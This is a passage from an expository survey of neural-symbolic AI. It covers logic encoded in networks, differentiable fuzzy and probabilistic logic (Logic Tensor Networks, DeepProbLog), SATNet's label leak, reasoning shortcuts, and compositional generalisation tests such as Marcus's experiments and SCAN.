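Hölldobler, Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr found a more ingenious method in 1999, which packs infinitely many truth values into one number. Take the program "0 is even" and "x + 1 is even if x is not even". Write a number in base 4 whose first digit after the point is 1 if the program currently counts 0 as even, whose second digit is 1 if it counts 1 as even, and so on. One step of inference sets the first digit to 1 and makes every later digit the opposite of the digit before it. Dividing by 4 shifts all the digits one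 place to the right, and subtracting the result from 0.1111…, which is 1/3, flips them. The whole step is therefore

y = 1/3 − x/4

A single unit with one weight can compute this. Starting from 0, its successive outputs are 0.333, 0.25, 0.271 and 0.266, approaching 4/15. In base 4 that limit is 0.101010…, whose digits give the correct answer for every whole number.

Most logic programs produce a function far more jagged than a straight line, but a network with enough hidden units can approximate that function as closely as desired if the program meets certain conditions. For several years, researchers had proved only that such networks exist. In 2005, Sebastian Bader, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues published the first practical way to build them.

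This method requires high precision. In the example, the digit for the number 10 is worth about 0.0000002, so a tiny change in a weight can reverse the answer. An ordinary 64-bit number has room for about 27 such digits. Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler later made more room by spreading the truth values over several numbers, but each extra number adds only a limited amount. In *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges* (2015), Garcez, Besold and colleagues concluded that first-order systems of this kind had worked only on small examples, and that attempts to make them useful in practice had failed. They included PAN in this group. Mathieu Guillame-Bert, Krysia Broda and Garcez had introduced PAN, a network that learns rules with variables, in *First-order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*.

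### Turning relations into propositions

A more practical approach uses an ordinary program to handle the variables before the data reaches the network. In *Inducing Relational Concepts with Neural Networks Via the LINUS System*, Basilio, Zaverucha and Garcez used an existing program, LINUS, to turn relations into yes-or-no features, and succeeded on some standard small tasks. Manoel França's thesis, *Relational Learning by Using Bottom Clauses into C-IL2P* (2012), introduced CILP++, which takes a broader set of features from each example.

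Suppose CILP++ has to learn what a grandparent is, and one example is that Anne is a grandparent of Carl. It collects the facts linked to this pair, such as that Anne is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Carl, and replaces the names with variables to get "X is a parent of Z" and "Z is a parent of Y". Each becomes an input unit that is on for this example. Because the names are gone, the trained network can classify pairs of people who were not in its training data, which the 1986 family-tree network could not do.

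França, Zaverucha and Garcez reported in 2014 that CILP++ was about as accurate as the symbolic rule learner Aleph and generally faster. A later comparison that included Logical Boltzmann Machines also showed no clear winner between CILP++ and Aleph.

The method has two drawbacks. It produces a great many features, though França and his co-authors found that they could often discard more than 90% of them with little loss of accuracy. The letters also depend on the order in which the program reads the facts. If Anne has another child, Dan, and the program reads about him first, then Dan becomes Z and Ben becomes W. The same family link is now represented by different input units, "X is a parent of W" and "W is a parent of Y", so the network has to learn the rule again for them.

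## How was logic made part of gradient training?

KBANN put its rules into the network before training began. By the mid-2010s, researchers could also write a logical rule as a chain of smooth arithmetic operations and train a network through it, because deep learning software could pass errors back through any such chain.

Differentiable logic makes logic usable in gradient training by calculating with numbers between 0 and 1. Ordinary logic has only two truth values, so a small change in a network's output often has no effect on the error. Suppose a network gives a picture a score of 0.4 for "animal", and the statement "this is an animal" counts as true only if the score is above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.41 leaves the statement false, so the error stays the same, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. In fuzzy logic, 0.4 is the statement's degree of truth. In probabilistic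 logic, the statement is either true or false, and 0.4 is the probability that it is true.

### Degrees of truth

Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez presented the best-known fuzzy system in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016). A longer paper of the same name, by Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), describes it in full. The system represents each object as a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and each property or relation as a function, usually a neural network, that takes one or more objects and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A variable stands for a list of examples. With three people for x and two for y, "x is a friend of y" produces a table of these outputs with three rows and two columns. Wherever x appears in a rule, it refers to the same rows, so ordinary computer memory handles variable binding.

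A network might score a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", which conflicts with the rule that every cat is an animal. If a and b are the scores of A and B, one common method computes "not A" as 1 − a and "A and B" as ab. "If A, then B" is then 1 − a + ab, which is 0.46 here. The loss is 1 minus this value, or 0.54. This equals a(1 − b), the penalty for a broken implication in Pinkas's penalty logic, applied to values between 0 and 1.

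The rule's truth rises at a rate of 0.9 as the "animal" score rises, and falls at a rate of 0.6 as the "cat" score rises. Training therefore raises the "animal" score and, less strongly, lowers the "cat" score. The main attraction is that this works on unlabelled pictures. Training needs other, labelled pictures to determine which of the two scores was wrong.

The rule also says "every", so the system has to combine its truth over many pictures. Logic Tensor Networks use

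1 − [average of (1 − u)ᵖ]^(1/p)

where u is the rule's truth for one picture and p sets how strict the result is. If the rule is fully true for three pictures and 0.2 true for a fourth, the result is 0.8 with p = 1 and 0.6 with p = 2. As p grows, it approaches 0.2, the worst case. A low p tolerates exceptions, and a high p concentrates training on them.

### The choice of "and"

Fuzzy logic has many versions of "and" that agree when both inputs are 0 or 1 but differ in between. *LTNtorch* (2024), a software package for Logic Tensor Networks, offers three. The table shows what each does when A is 0.3 and B is 0.6:

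| Version | Formula | Truth of "A and B" | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Emile van Krieken and colleagues compared many of these operations in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020). The Gödel version passes a gradient to at most one input, so a rule with a hundred conditions corrects only one of them per example. The Łukasiewicz version passes back no gradient while the scores are low, which is when a network most needs correcting. The product works better but shrinks as conditions are added, so a thousand conditions that are each 0.99 true have a product of about 0.00004. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying avoids this, but according to *logLTN* (2023), a system that mixes ordinary and logarithmic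 values cannot handle some formulas, such as "either everything is P or everything is Q".

Implications cause further problems, which van Krieken's group examined in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020). With the Gödel implication, which performs poorly in practice, the cat rule would only raise "animal" and never lower "cat". The product-based formula above has the opposite bias. For a picture of a chair that scores 0.1 for both, the gradient is 0.1 for "animal" and −0.9 for "cat". Most pictures in a large collection don't show cats, so most of the rule's gradient goes to lowering "cat" scores that are already low. The group designed an implication with more even gradients, and it did better on several tasks with few labels.

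Fuzzy logic also breaks some laws of classical logic, whichever operations are chosen. With the product, "A and A" is 0.25 when A is 0.5, although it means the same as A, so the loss depends on how a rule is written. With the Łukasiewicz operations, "A or B" and "not A or not B" are both completely true when A and B are each 0.5. Together the two statements require exactly one of A and B to be true, but the network can fully satisfy them without favoring either one.

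Badreddine and colleagues used the system for classification, clustering, regression and reasoning about relations. They chose small, explanatory examples to show that one language could express all these tasks, so the results give little evidence of how the system compares with the best method for each.

### Adding up possible worlds

The probabilistic route goes back to Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington published in 2006. A designer writes first-order rules and gives each one a weight. A "world" is a complete list of which facts are true, and its probability is proportional to

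exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ)

where w is a rule's weight and n is the number of cases in which the rule holds. If a rule has a weight of 1.5, each additional case that breaks it makes a world about 4.5 times less likely. This is penalty logic with probabilities, extended to rules with variables. A program could learn the weights from data, but the data had to be facts that were already in symbols. These systems could not look at a picture.

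Jingyi Xu and colleagues applied the idea of adding up worlds to the outputs of a neural network in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). The semantic loss is −log of the probability that the outputs obey a rule. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for horse, and the rule is that exactly one is true. Three worlds obey it:

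0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.488

The loss is 0.72, and its gradient raises the probability of "cat" and lowers the other two. The network therefore learns to favor one class even for images without labels. Adding this loss brought ordinary networks close to the best results of the time on three standard image collections when only some of the images had labels.

Semantic loss depends only on which worlds obey the rule, so two ways of writing the same rule always give the same loss. But the rule is used only during training, so the network can still break it on a new picture. Semantic loss is also limited to propositional logic, as *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains when contrasting it with DeepProbLog, a programming language that handles variables and still uses its rules after training.

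### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built on ProbLog, an existing language whose programs consist of rules and probabilistic facts. In their example, a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2. Either one sets off an alarm, Mary hears the alarm with a probability of 0.5, and if she hears it she calls. The chance of at least one of the two events is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so the chance that Mary calls is 0.14. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of these probabilities. The logic works as before and can also compute how the answer would change with each probability, which lets backpropagation continue into the network.

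The standard demonstration is the addition of handwritten digits. The training data are pairs of digit images from MNIST, a widely used collection, and each pair is labeled only with its sum. The program's one rule is that the sum of two images is Z if the first shows a digit M, the second shows a digit N, and Z is M + N. A neural network has to learn to classify single digits without receiving labels for them.

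Suppose the images show a 1 and a 2, so the label is 3. Partway through training, the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the digits 0 to 3, and gives the second 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Four pairs of digits explain the label:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 78.9% |
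| 2 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2.6% |

The probability of the label is the total, 0.38, and the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. The total rises at a rate of 0.6 as the first image's probability of being a 1 rises, because a 1 there must be paired with a 2 in the second image, which has a probability of 0.6. It rises at a rate of only 0.2 as the first image's probability of being a 2 rises. The second image's gradient likewise depends on the probabilities for the first, so the predictions for each image serve as a partial label for the other.

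The network's last step makes its ten probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Through this step, the gradient changes each digit's score in proportion to its share in the table minus its current probability. For the first image, this difference is 0.789 − 0.5 = +0.29 for a 1, −0.14 for a 2, and −0.07 each for a 0 and a 3. For the second image, it is +0.19 for a 2, −0.04 for a 1, and −0.07 each for a 0 and a 3. Both images pass through the same network, so each sum gives it two images to learn from.

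In the table, the network is already partly right. An untrained network starts by learning from the extreme sums. Only 0 + 0 makes 0 and only 9 + 9 makes 18, so those labels identify both digits. Once the network recognises 0s, it can learn to recognise 1s from pairs that sum to 1, and so on.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an image network that classified pairs of digit images directly into the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate, even than a version of the network that processed the two images separately. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program, which the ordinary network could not do. DeepProbLog was somewhat less accurate on these longer numbers, because one misread digit makes the whole sum wrong.

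In another test, DeepProbLog had to complete a sorting program that lacked the step for deciding whether to swap two numbers. It learned the step from lists of up to six numbers and then sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, also did this after training on lists of two or three numbers, but got only 21% right after training on lists of four.

### The cost of counting

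The number of possible worlds grows exponentially with the number of facts. Two single digits have 100 possible worlds. Two four-digit numbers have 100 million, and in 10,000 of these the numbers add up to 9,999. Summing over all the worlds that obey the rules is a #P-complete problem, even harder than the satisfiability problem, which requires finding only one.

DeepProbLog avoids listing every world by first rewriting the formula so that each shared part is computed once. In the burglary example, it multiplies the chance of an alarm by the chance that Mary hears it, instead of adding up every combination of burglary, earthquake and hearing. Column addition has a similar structure, because each column depends on its neighbour only through the carry. Many formulas have no such structure, and their rewritten versions can be exponentially large. In the sorting test, training took 11 seconds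 for lists of two numbers, 32 seconds for four and 245 seconds for six.

Some systems approximate the total instead of computing it exactly. Scallop, which Jiani Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps only the few most probable explanations. Keeping two in the example above gives 0.36 instead of 0.38, with half the computation. Keeping one gives 0.30, but training then strengthens only that explanation, even if it is wrong. In 2023, van Krieken and colleagues instead trained an extra network to predict the total. Their system, A-NeSI, learned to add 15-digit numbers, while competing systems had stopped at four digits.

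Zhi-Hua Zhou's abductive learning trains a network without passing gradients through the logic. If the network reads a pair of digits as 1 and 1 but their sum is labeled 3, a conventional reasoner looks for the smallest change that makes the sum right, such as 1 and 2, and the network trains on this correction as if it were a true label. The reasoner can be any program. However, 2 and 1 is an equally small change, and the reasoner may pick the wrong one.

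### Learning the rules as well

In all these systems, a person writes the rules. Two projects from 2017 tried to learn them by gradient descent.

Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel's neural theorem prover works backwards from a question through rules and facts, as the logic programming language Prolog does. Prolog requires symbols to match exactly, but the neural theorem prover gives each symbol a vector and scores a match by how close the vectors are, so a rule about "grandfather" can also apply to a fact about "grandpa". A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and the answer gets the score of the best proof. For the system to learn rules, the designer supplies templates such as "if x has relation P to z and z has relation Q to y, then x has relation R to y", where P, Q and R are vectors that training adjusts. After training, a person can read the rule by finding the known relation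 closest to each vector.

The best version predicted missing facts more accurately than ComplEx, a leading method of the time, on three of four small collections of facts. The collections were small because any two symbols match to some degree, so the prover had to consider every fact as a possible step in every proof. Later versions considered only the nearest matches.

Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette at DeepMind presented differentiable inductive logic programming in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). The system generates every candidate rule that fits a template and gives the candidates adjustable weights. It applies all of them to the known facts for a fixed number of steps, mixes the conclusions according to the weights, and compares the result with labelled examples. Training shifts the weight towards the rules that give the right answers.

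To learn what an even number is, for example, the system had to invent a helper relation, "two more than", and use it in the rule that a number is even if it is two more than an even number. Its main advantage over earlier rule learners was that it could tolerate wrong labels. A conventional program looks for rules that fit every example, so it may find none when some examples are false. In this system, a few wrong labels only add to the error. But the system has to hold every candidate rule in memory at once, so Evans and Grefenstette limited it to very short rules about at most two objects at a time.

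### SATNet and the leaked labels

Learning rules from pictures is harder still, because the network must also learn which inputs each symbol stands for, a task called symbol grounding. *SATNet* (2019), by Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti and colleagues, appeared to solve a hard case of symbol grounding. It is a network layer that contains a solver for maximum satisfiability, the problem of making as many logical clauses true as possible. The clauses are the layer's weights, so training can discover them. To obtain gradients, the layer replaces each true or false value with a vector that can point in any direction, solves this smoother problem, and calculates how the solution would shift if the clauses changed.

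Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles with their solutions, without telling it the rules. It solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles, while the better of two conventional networks solved 15.1%. It scored the same when they scrambled the positions of the cells, so it had not relied on the layout of the grid. They then replaced the given numbers with pictures of handwritten digits, which an image network had to read first, and SATNet solved 63.2% of the puzzles. The image network read 99.2% of digits correctly, and a puzzle has 36.2 of them on average, so even a perfect solver would have solved only about 0.992³⁶·², or 74.7%. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at one of the field's main conferences.

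In 2020, Chang, Flokas and colleagues found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that the image network had been receiving the correct digits during training. The training error compared SATNet's output with the complete solution, including the cells that were filled in at the start. This is harmless when the given cells are numbers, because the layer copies them. When they are pictures, any error in a given cell comes from misreading the picture, so the comparison gave the image network the correct digit for each picture.

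When Chang and colleagues left the given cells out of the comparison, SATNet solved none of the visual puzzles in any of ten runs. It did as well as before when the puzzles were given as numbers instead of images. Even when the given cells leaked the digit labels, eight of ten runs on the visual puzzles failed completely. In the two that worked, the image network first learned to read digits from the leaked labels, and the layer started to solve puzzles only after that.

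They also tried a much simpler test, in which the system only had to read one digit and switch on the matching output. Some settings did no better than chance, though careful tuning brought the accuracy to 99%. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) fixed the visual version by training the image network without labels before connecting it to SATNet, which then reached full accuracy with no leaked labels. These results support only the narrow conclusion that a layer can have good gradients and still fail to train the network that feeds into it.

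### Right answers from wrong concepts

SATNet's failure was at least visible in its scores. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that satisfies the rules and the labels with wrongly learned concepts, and the scores do not reveal it. The simplest case uses pictures of 0 and 1 and a label that is 1 if the two digits differ, a function known as XOR. Suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

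| Digits shown | Correct label | Digits read | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every label is correct, so the loss is as low as it can be. More examples would not help, because the table already covers every case.

If a network processes each digit separately, the swap is the only shortcut. A network that reads both pictures at once can read 0, 0 as either 0, 0 or 1, 1, and it also has two possible readings for each of the other three pairs. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings that all give the correct labels. Only one is right, so there are 15 shortcuts. In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, that label multiplies the number of possible readings by Mᴹ, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025,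 revised August 2026).

Addition avoids the problem when the data include every sum and the network reads each digit separately, because only one pair of digits gives the lowest sum and only one gives the highest. With less data, the problem can occur. Suppose the only examples are 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and 3 and 2 with the sum 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right. Two more examples, 5 and 5 with the sum 10 and 5 and 3 with the sum 8, rule out every wrong reading of these digits.

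A shortcut does no harm if only the labels need to be correct, but it matters when someone reuses the concepts or relies on them as an explanation. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two always stops when it should. But in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the same network will drive at pedestrians. Shortcuts also weaken one of the main arguments for neural-symbolic systems, that a person can follow their reasoning, because the car would give a red light as its reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian.

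### When do the rules pin down the concepts?

In probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, every shortcut is a mixture of the fixed misreadings counted in the XOR example. If there are none, a system that predicts the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. Some fuzzy systems lack this guarantee, because a misreading that uses partial truth values can satisfy their rules even when no misreading that uses only true and false does.

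In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) asked how hard it is to check a set of rules before training. Their example has four outputs that should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The rules say that the first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 also settles the third, which leaves two assignments. Then fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one.

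Takemura and colleagues proved that swapping pairs of concepts is not enough to find every shortcut. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but shifting all three by one does not, so there are three valid assignments. They also proved that deciding whether any shortcut exists is, in the worst case, as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like computing DeepProbLog's sum. Their program still checked eight small benchmark problems exactly, and it can add rules until only one assignment remains.

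rsbench, a collection of test problems that Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, includes arithmetic, logic puzzles and driving scenes. It also comes with a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. The tool assumes that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the calculation becomes far too large for current solvers.

### Remedies

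The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, as SATNet's leak did by accident. Labelling takes a lot of work, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs a label. Prototypes reduce this work. A person labels a few examples of each concept, and the network has to place new inputs near the examples they resemble.

A second task that uses the same concepts can also help if it rules out the misreadings that the first task allows. In the example with two sums, suppose each pair also has a label for whether its first digit is larger. This excludes the earlier misreading, which turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4. But a network that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets every label right. Adding the product of each pair as a third label leaves only the correct reading.

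Remedies that need no labels tend to remove only some shortcuts. If the network also has to reconstruct the picture from the concepts, it cannot merge two digits into one, but it can still swap them. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison, concept labels and prototypes each prevented every shortcut on the arithmetic problems and on scenes of simple shapes, but neither did so on driving scenes. The comparison is incomplete because nobody had tried most of the remedies on most of the problems. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that shortcuts also depend on how a system connects its rules to the network, and reduced them by encoding rules and constraints together in one matrix.

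If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can at least represent uncertainty about the concepts involved. A network trained on XOR and shown a 1 and a 0 can't distinguish that pair from 0 and 1, so it should give each pair a probability of 0.5. Most systems cannot represent this distribution, because they treat the outputs for the two digits as independent to make the counting easier. If each digit has a probability of 0.5 of being a 1, the pair 1, 1 gets 0.25, although it contradicts the label.

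A method called BEARS gets around this by training five to ten networks and encouraging their predictions to differ. In the driving example, the networks confuse pedestrians and red lights in different ways but agree about green lights, so their average is uncertain only about the concepts that the rules don't settle. A person can then label just those concepts. NeSyDM, a newer method by van Krieken and colleagues, uses a single network that predicts the concepts step by step, each depending on those before it. It matched or beat BEARS in their tests.

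The problem is worse when the system learns the rules along with the concepts, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. Many remedies that work with fixed rules then fail, and even labels for every concept do not guarantee that the system finds the right rules.

### Scale and use

Differentiable logic had become easy to use by 2026. Logic Tensor Networks run on the same software as other neural networks, and DeepProbLog and its successors offer complete programming languages. People have begun to apply these systems beyond the usual research puzzles. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses Logic Tensor Networks to predict the outcome of business processes such as loan applications, with rules as an additional training signal.

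The evidence still comes mostly from small problems. The usual tests are handwritten digits, simple shapes and Sudoku, and the simplified driving problem that researchers often use to explain shortcuts has only three concepts. DeepProbLog can guarantee that its answers never contradict its rules, which would be valuable in a car or a hospital, but the guarantee applies only to the concepts the network outputs. If the network misses a pedestrian, the system's answer can follow the rules and still be unsafe.

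The larger obstacle is that someone has to list the concepts before training starts, and usually write the rules too. This is easy for addition and possible for traffic law. Nobody has such a list for ordinary language. Neural networks made their greatest advances in language during the same years, without any logic in their training objective.

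## Can ordinary networks learn to recombine what they know?

The networks behind those advances in language had no built-in rules or variables. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that such networks could recombine familiar parts only by accident. From the late 1990s, researchers designed tests of this claim.

### Copying numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus began with one of the simplest possible rules, that the output is the same as the input. He trained networks with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy them, but one trained only on even numbers failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

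The network failed because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that sends the signal. In binary, even numbers end in 0, so the last input unit was always off during training, and the weights leading from it kept their random starting values. The last output unit always had a target of 0, so training pushed it towards 0 for every input. The network learned to copy the other nine digits, but the weights into those nine output units had no effect on the tenth.

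Marcus described this limit in terms of a "training space". An input lies inside the space if each of its feature values appeared in training, even if never in that combination. If a network is trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0, odd numbers lie outside the space because they end in 1. Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time could generalise inside the space but not beyond it, whereas the adults he asked informally had no trouble copying an odd number. He accepted that the network's answer, a copy ending in 0, was a reasonable guess given its training.

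Marcus trained a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden activity back in at the next step, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When he gave it "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket", a word it had not seen in training. The 1986 family-tree network had the same problem with any new person.

### Infants and "ga ti ga"

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that 7-month-old infants could recognize a pattern in syllables they had not heard before. The infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences with one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). They then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern they knew, and the average looking time was 9.0 seconds for the new pattern and 6.3 for the familiar one. A second experiment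 ruled out the possibility that shared sound features had helped the infants. A third compared AAB with ABB, so that they could not succeed just by noticing a repetition. Across the three experiments, 46 of 48 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern.

Marcus concluded that minds need operations over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", and he developed the argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He objected to networks without variables, not to neural networks in general, and he mentioned SHRUTI and LISA as ways of building variables in.

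Connectionists replied that old and new items can share a code even if the raw input looks different. For example, if infants hear each syllable as louder or softer than the one before, new sentences produce some of the same codes as old ones, and ordinary statistical learning could find the pattern in those codes. Infants might also detect repeated syllables directly. Marcus answered that detecting a repetition requires storing one syllable and comparing another with it, which is already an operation over variables. By this stage the two sides agreed that something has to make the comparison, but disagreed about whether to call it a rule.

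The evidence from infants has since weakened badly. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the study in four laboratories with the original recordings and 96 infants. The infants looked equally long at both patterns. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence of no effect, and only one of their 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning. Dozens of smaller studies had reported the effect, but a large test with a plan fixed in advance deserves more weight.

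Marcus's argument about networks does not depend on evidence from infants, because adults can clearly extend such patterns. He also cited an experiment in which children under two heard a made-up noun only as the subject of a sentence and then used it as an object.

### Teaching a network to jump twice

Twenty years later, recurrent networks were translating between languages well enough for everyday use. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether these more powerful networks had overcome the old limits. They created SCAN, a small language of commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation.

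Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the standard design, in which one recurrent network reads the command and another writes the actions. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways:

| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
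| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had seen "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice" in training, but almost never translated "jump twice" correctly. "Turn left" was much easier because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". The network did not apply what it had learned about "run twice" to "jump" because its internal code for "jump" was unlike its codes for other commands. On a scale where identical codes score 1, the code for "run" scored 0.73 against "look" and 0.65 against "walk", but the code for "jump" scored only 0.15 against the most similar code.

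Accuracy improved only gradually as more combinations of "jump" with other words were added to training. With eight combinations, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. A person who knows what "twice" means can understand "jump twice" without any such examples. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong.

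The gap between the first row and the last mattered because researchers normally tested networks on a random sample of held-out data. By that standard the networks had mastered SCAN, and training on just 4% of the commands was enough for 93% accuracy. But almost every piece of a test command had appeared in training, so a network could do well by recombining familiar chunks, without a general rule for "twice". Lake and Baroni also added a made-up adjective, "daxy", to the training data of a small English–French translator, always in the sentence "I am daxy". The translator then got only one of eight simple sentences such as "you are daxy" right.

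SCAN's harder tests had problems. Nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run", and Lake and Baroni conceded that the data may therefore give a network too little evidence. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, avoided this problem by testing new combinations of words that the network had already seen combined with others, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised better on these tests but still not by rule. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) pointed out a flaw in the length test. A command such as "walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, so it never appears in training, and about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form. A network could therefore fail because the phrase was new or because the answer was long. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that even a high score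 on SCAN would not necessarily show strong generalisation.

### How researchers solved SCAN

Within a few years, several methods passed the tests that had defeated the recurrent networks. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) lists their accuracies:

| Method | "jump" | "around right" | Longer commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 69.2% | 56.7% | 0% |
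| Network built to treat certain words as interchangeable | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% |
| Network that controls a symbolic stack machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both methods with perfect scores have symbolic parts. *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (2020) describes one of them, in which a neural network chooses operations and a conventional program carries them out, storing partial results on a stack and joining them. A network with a trainable stack but no such program did no better than ordinary networks on long commands.

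However, the stack machine scored about 0% on PCFG, a harder test in which commands rearrange strings of letters. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) introduced PCFG and argued for testing several abilities separately instead of giving one overall score. The Recursive Machine, which learns a grammar and a meaning for each symbol, scored 100% on both tests.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced CFQ, a large set of questions with matching database queries. It also introduced a way to split the data so that training and test sets contain the same basic elements but combine them differently, to an adjustable degree. The more the combinations differed, the less accurate all three standard networks were. In the same paper, transformers, the design behind today's language models, scored 0% on SCAN's length test.

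Large language models then solved the length test without training on it. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) used two prompts. The first contained eight examples of how to break a long command into short ones, so that "jump around left thrice" becomes "jump left", then "jump around left", then the whole command. The second contained 14 examples of translations. The model worked through the short commands in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, and translated 99.7% of the test commands correctly. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) reports 8.2% for a version of GPT-3 that had trained on thousands of SCAN commands but did not write out steps.

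The researchers chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every SCAN word, and their other eight examples showed the model how to break a command into parts. The result shows that a network can reliably apply a rule to longer cases when it is given the rule and works in small steps, which is different from what Lake and Baroni had asked for.

### Practising on 100,000 small languages

In their 2017 paper, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it practised on many tasks with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023) and compared the network's performance with people's. They claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

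In the task, made-up words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then translated ten new phrases. A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared in the examples only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN.

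The network was a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode, it received the examples and a new phrase as one input and had to translate the phrase. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights, so the network could learn the test language only from the examples in its input.

| | People | Network |
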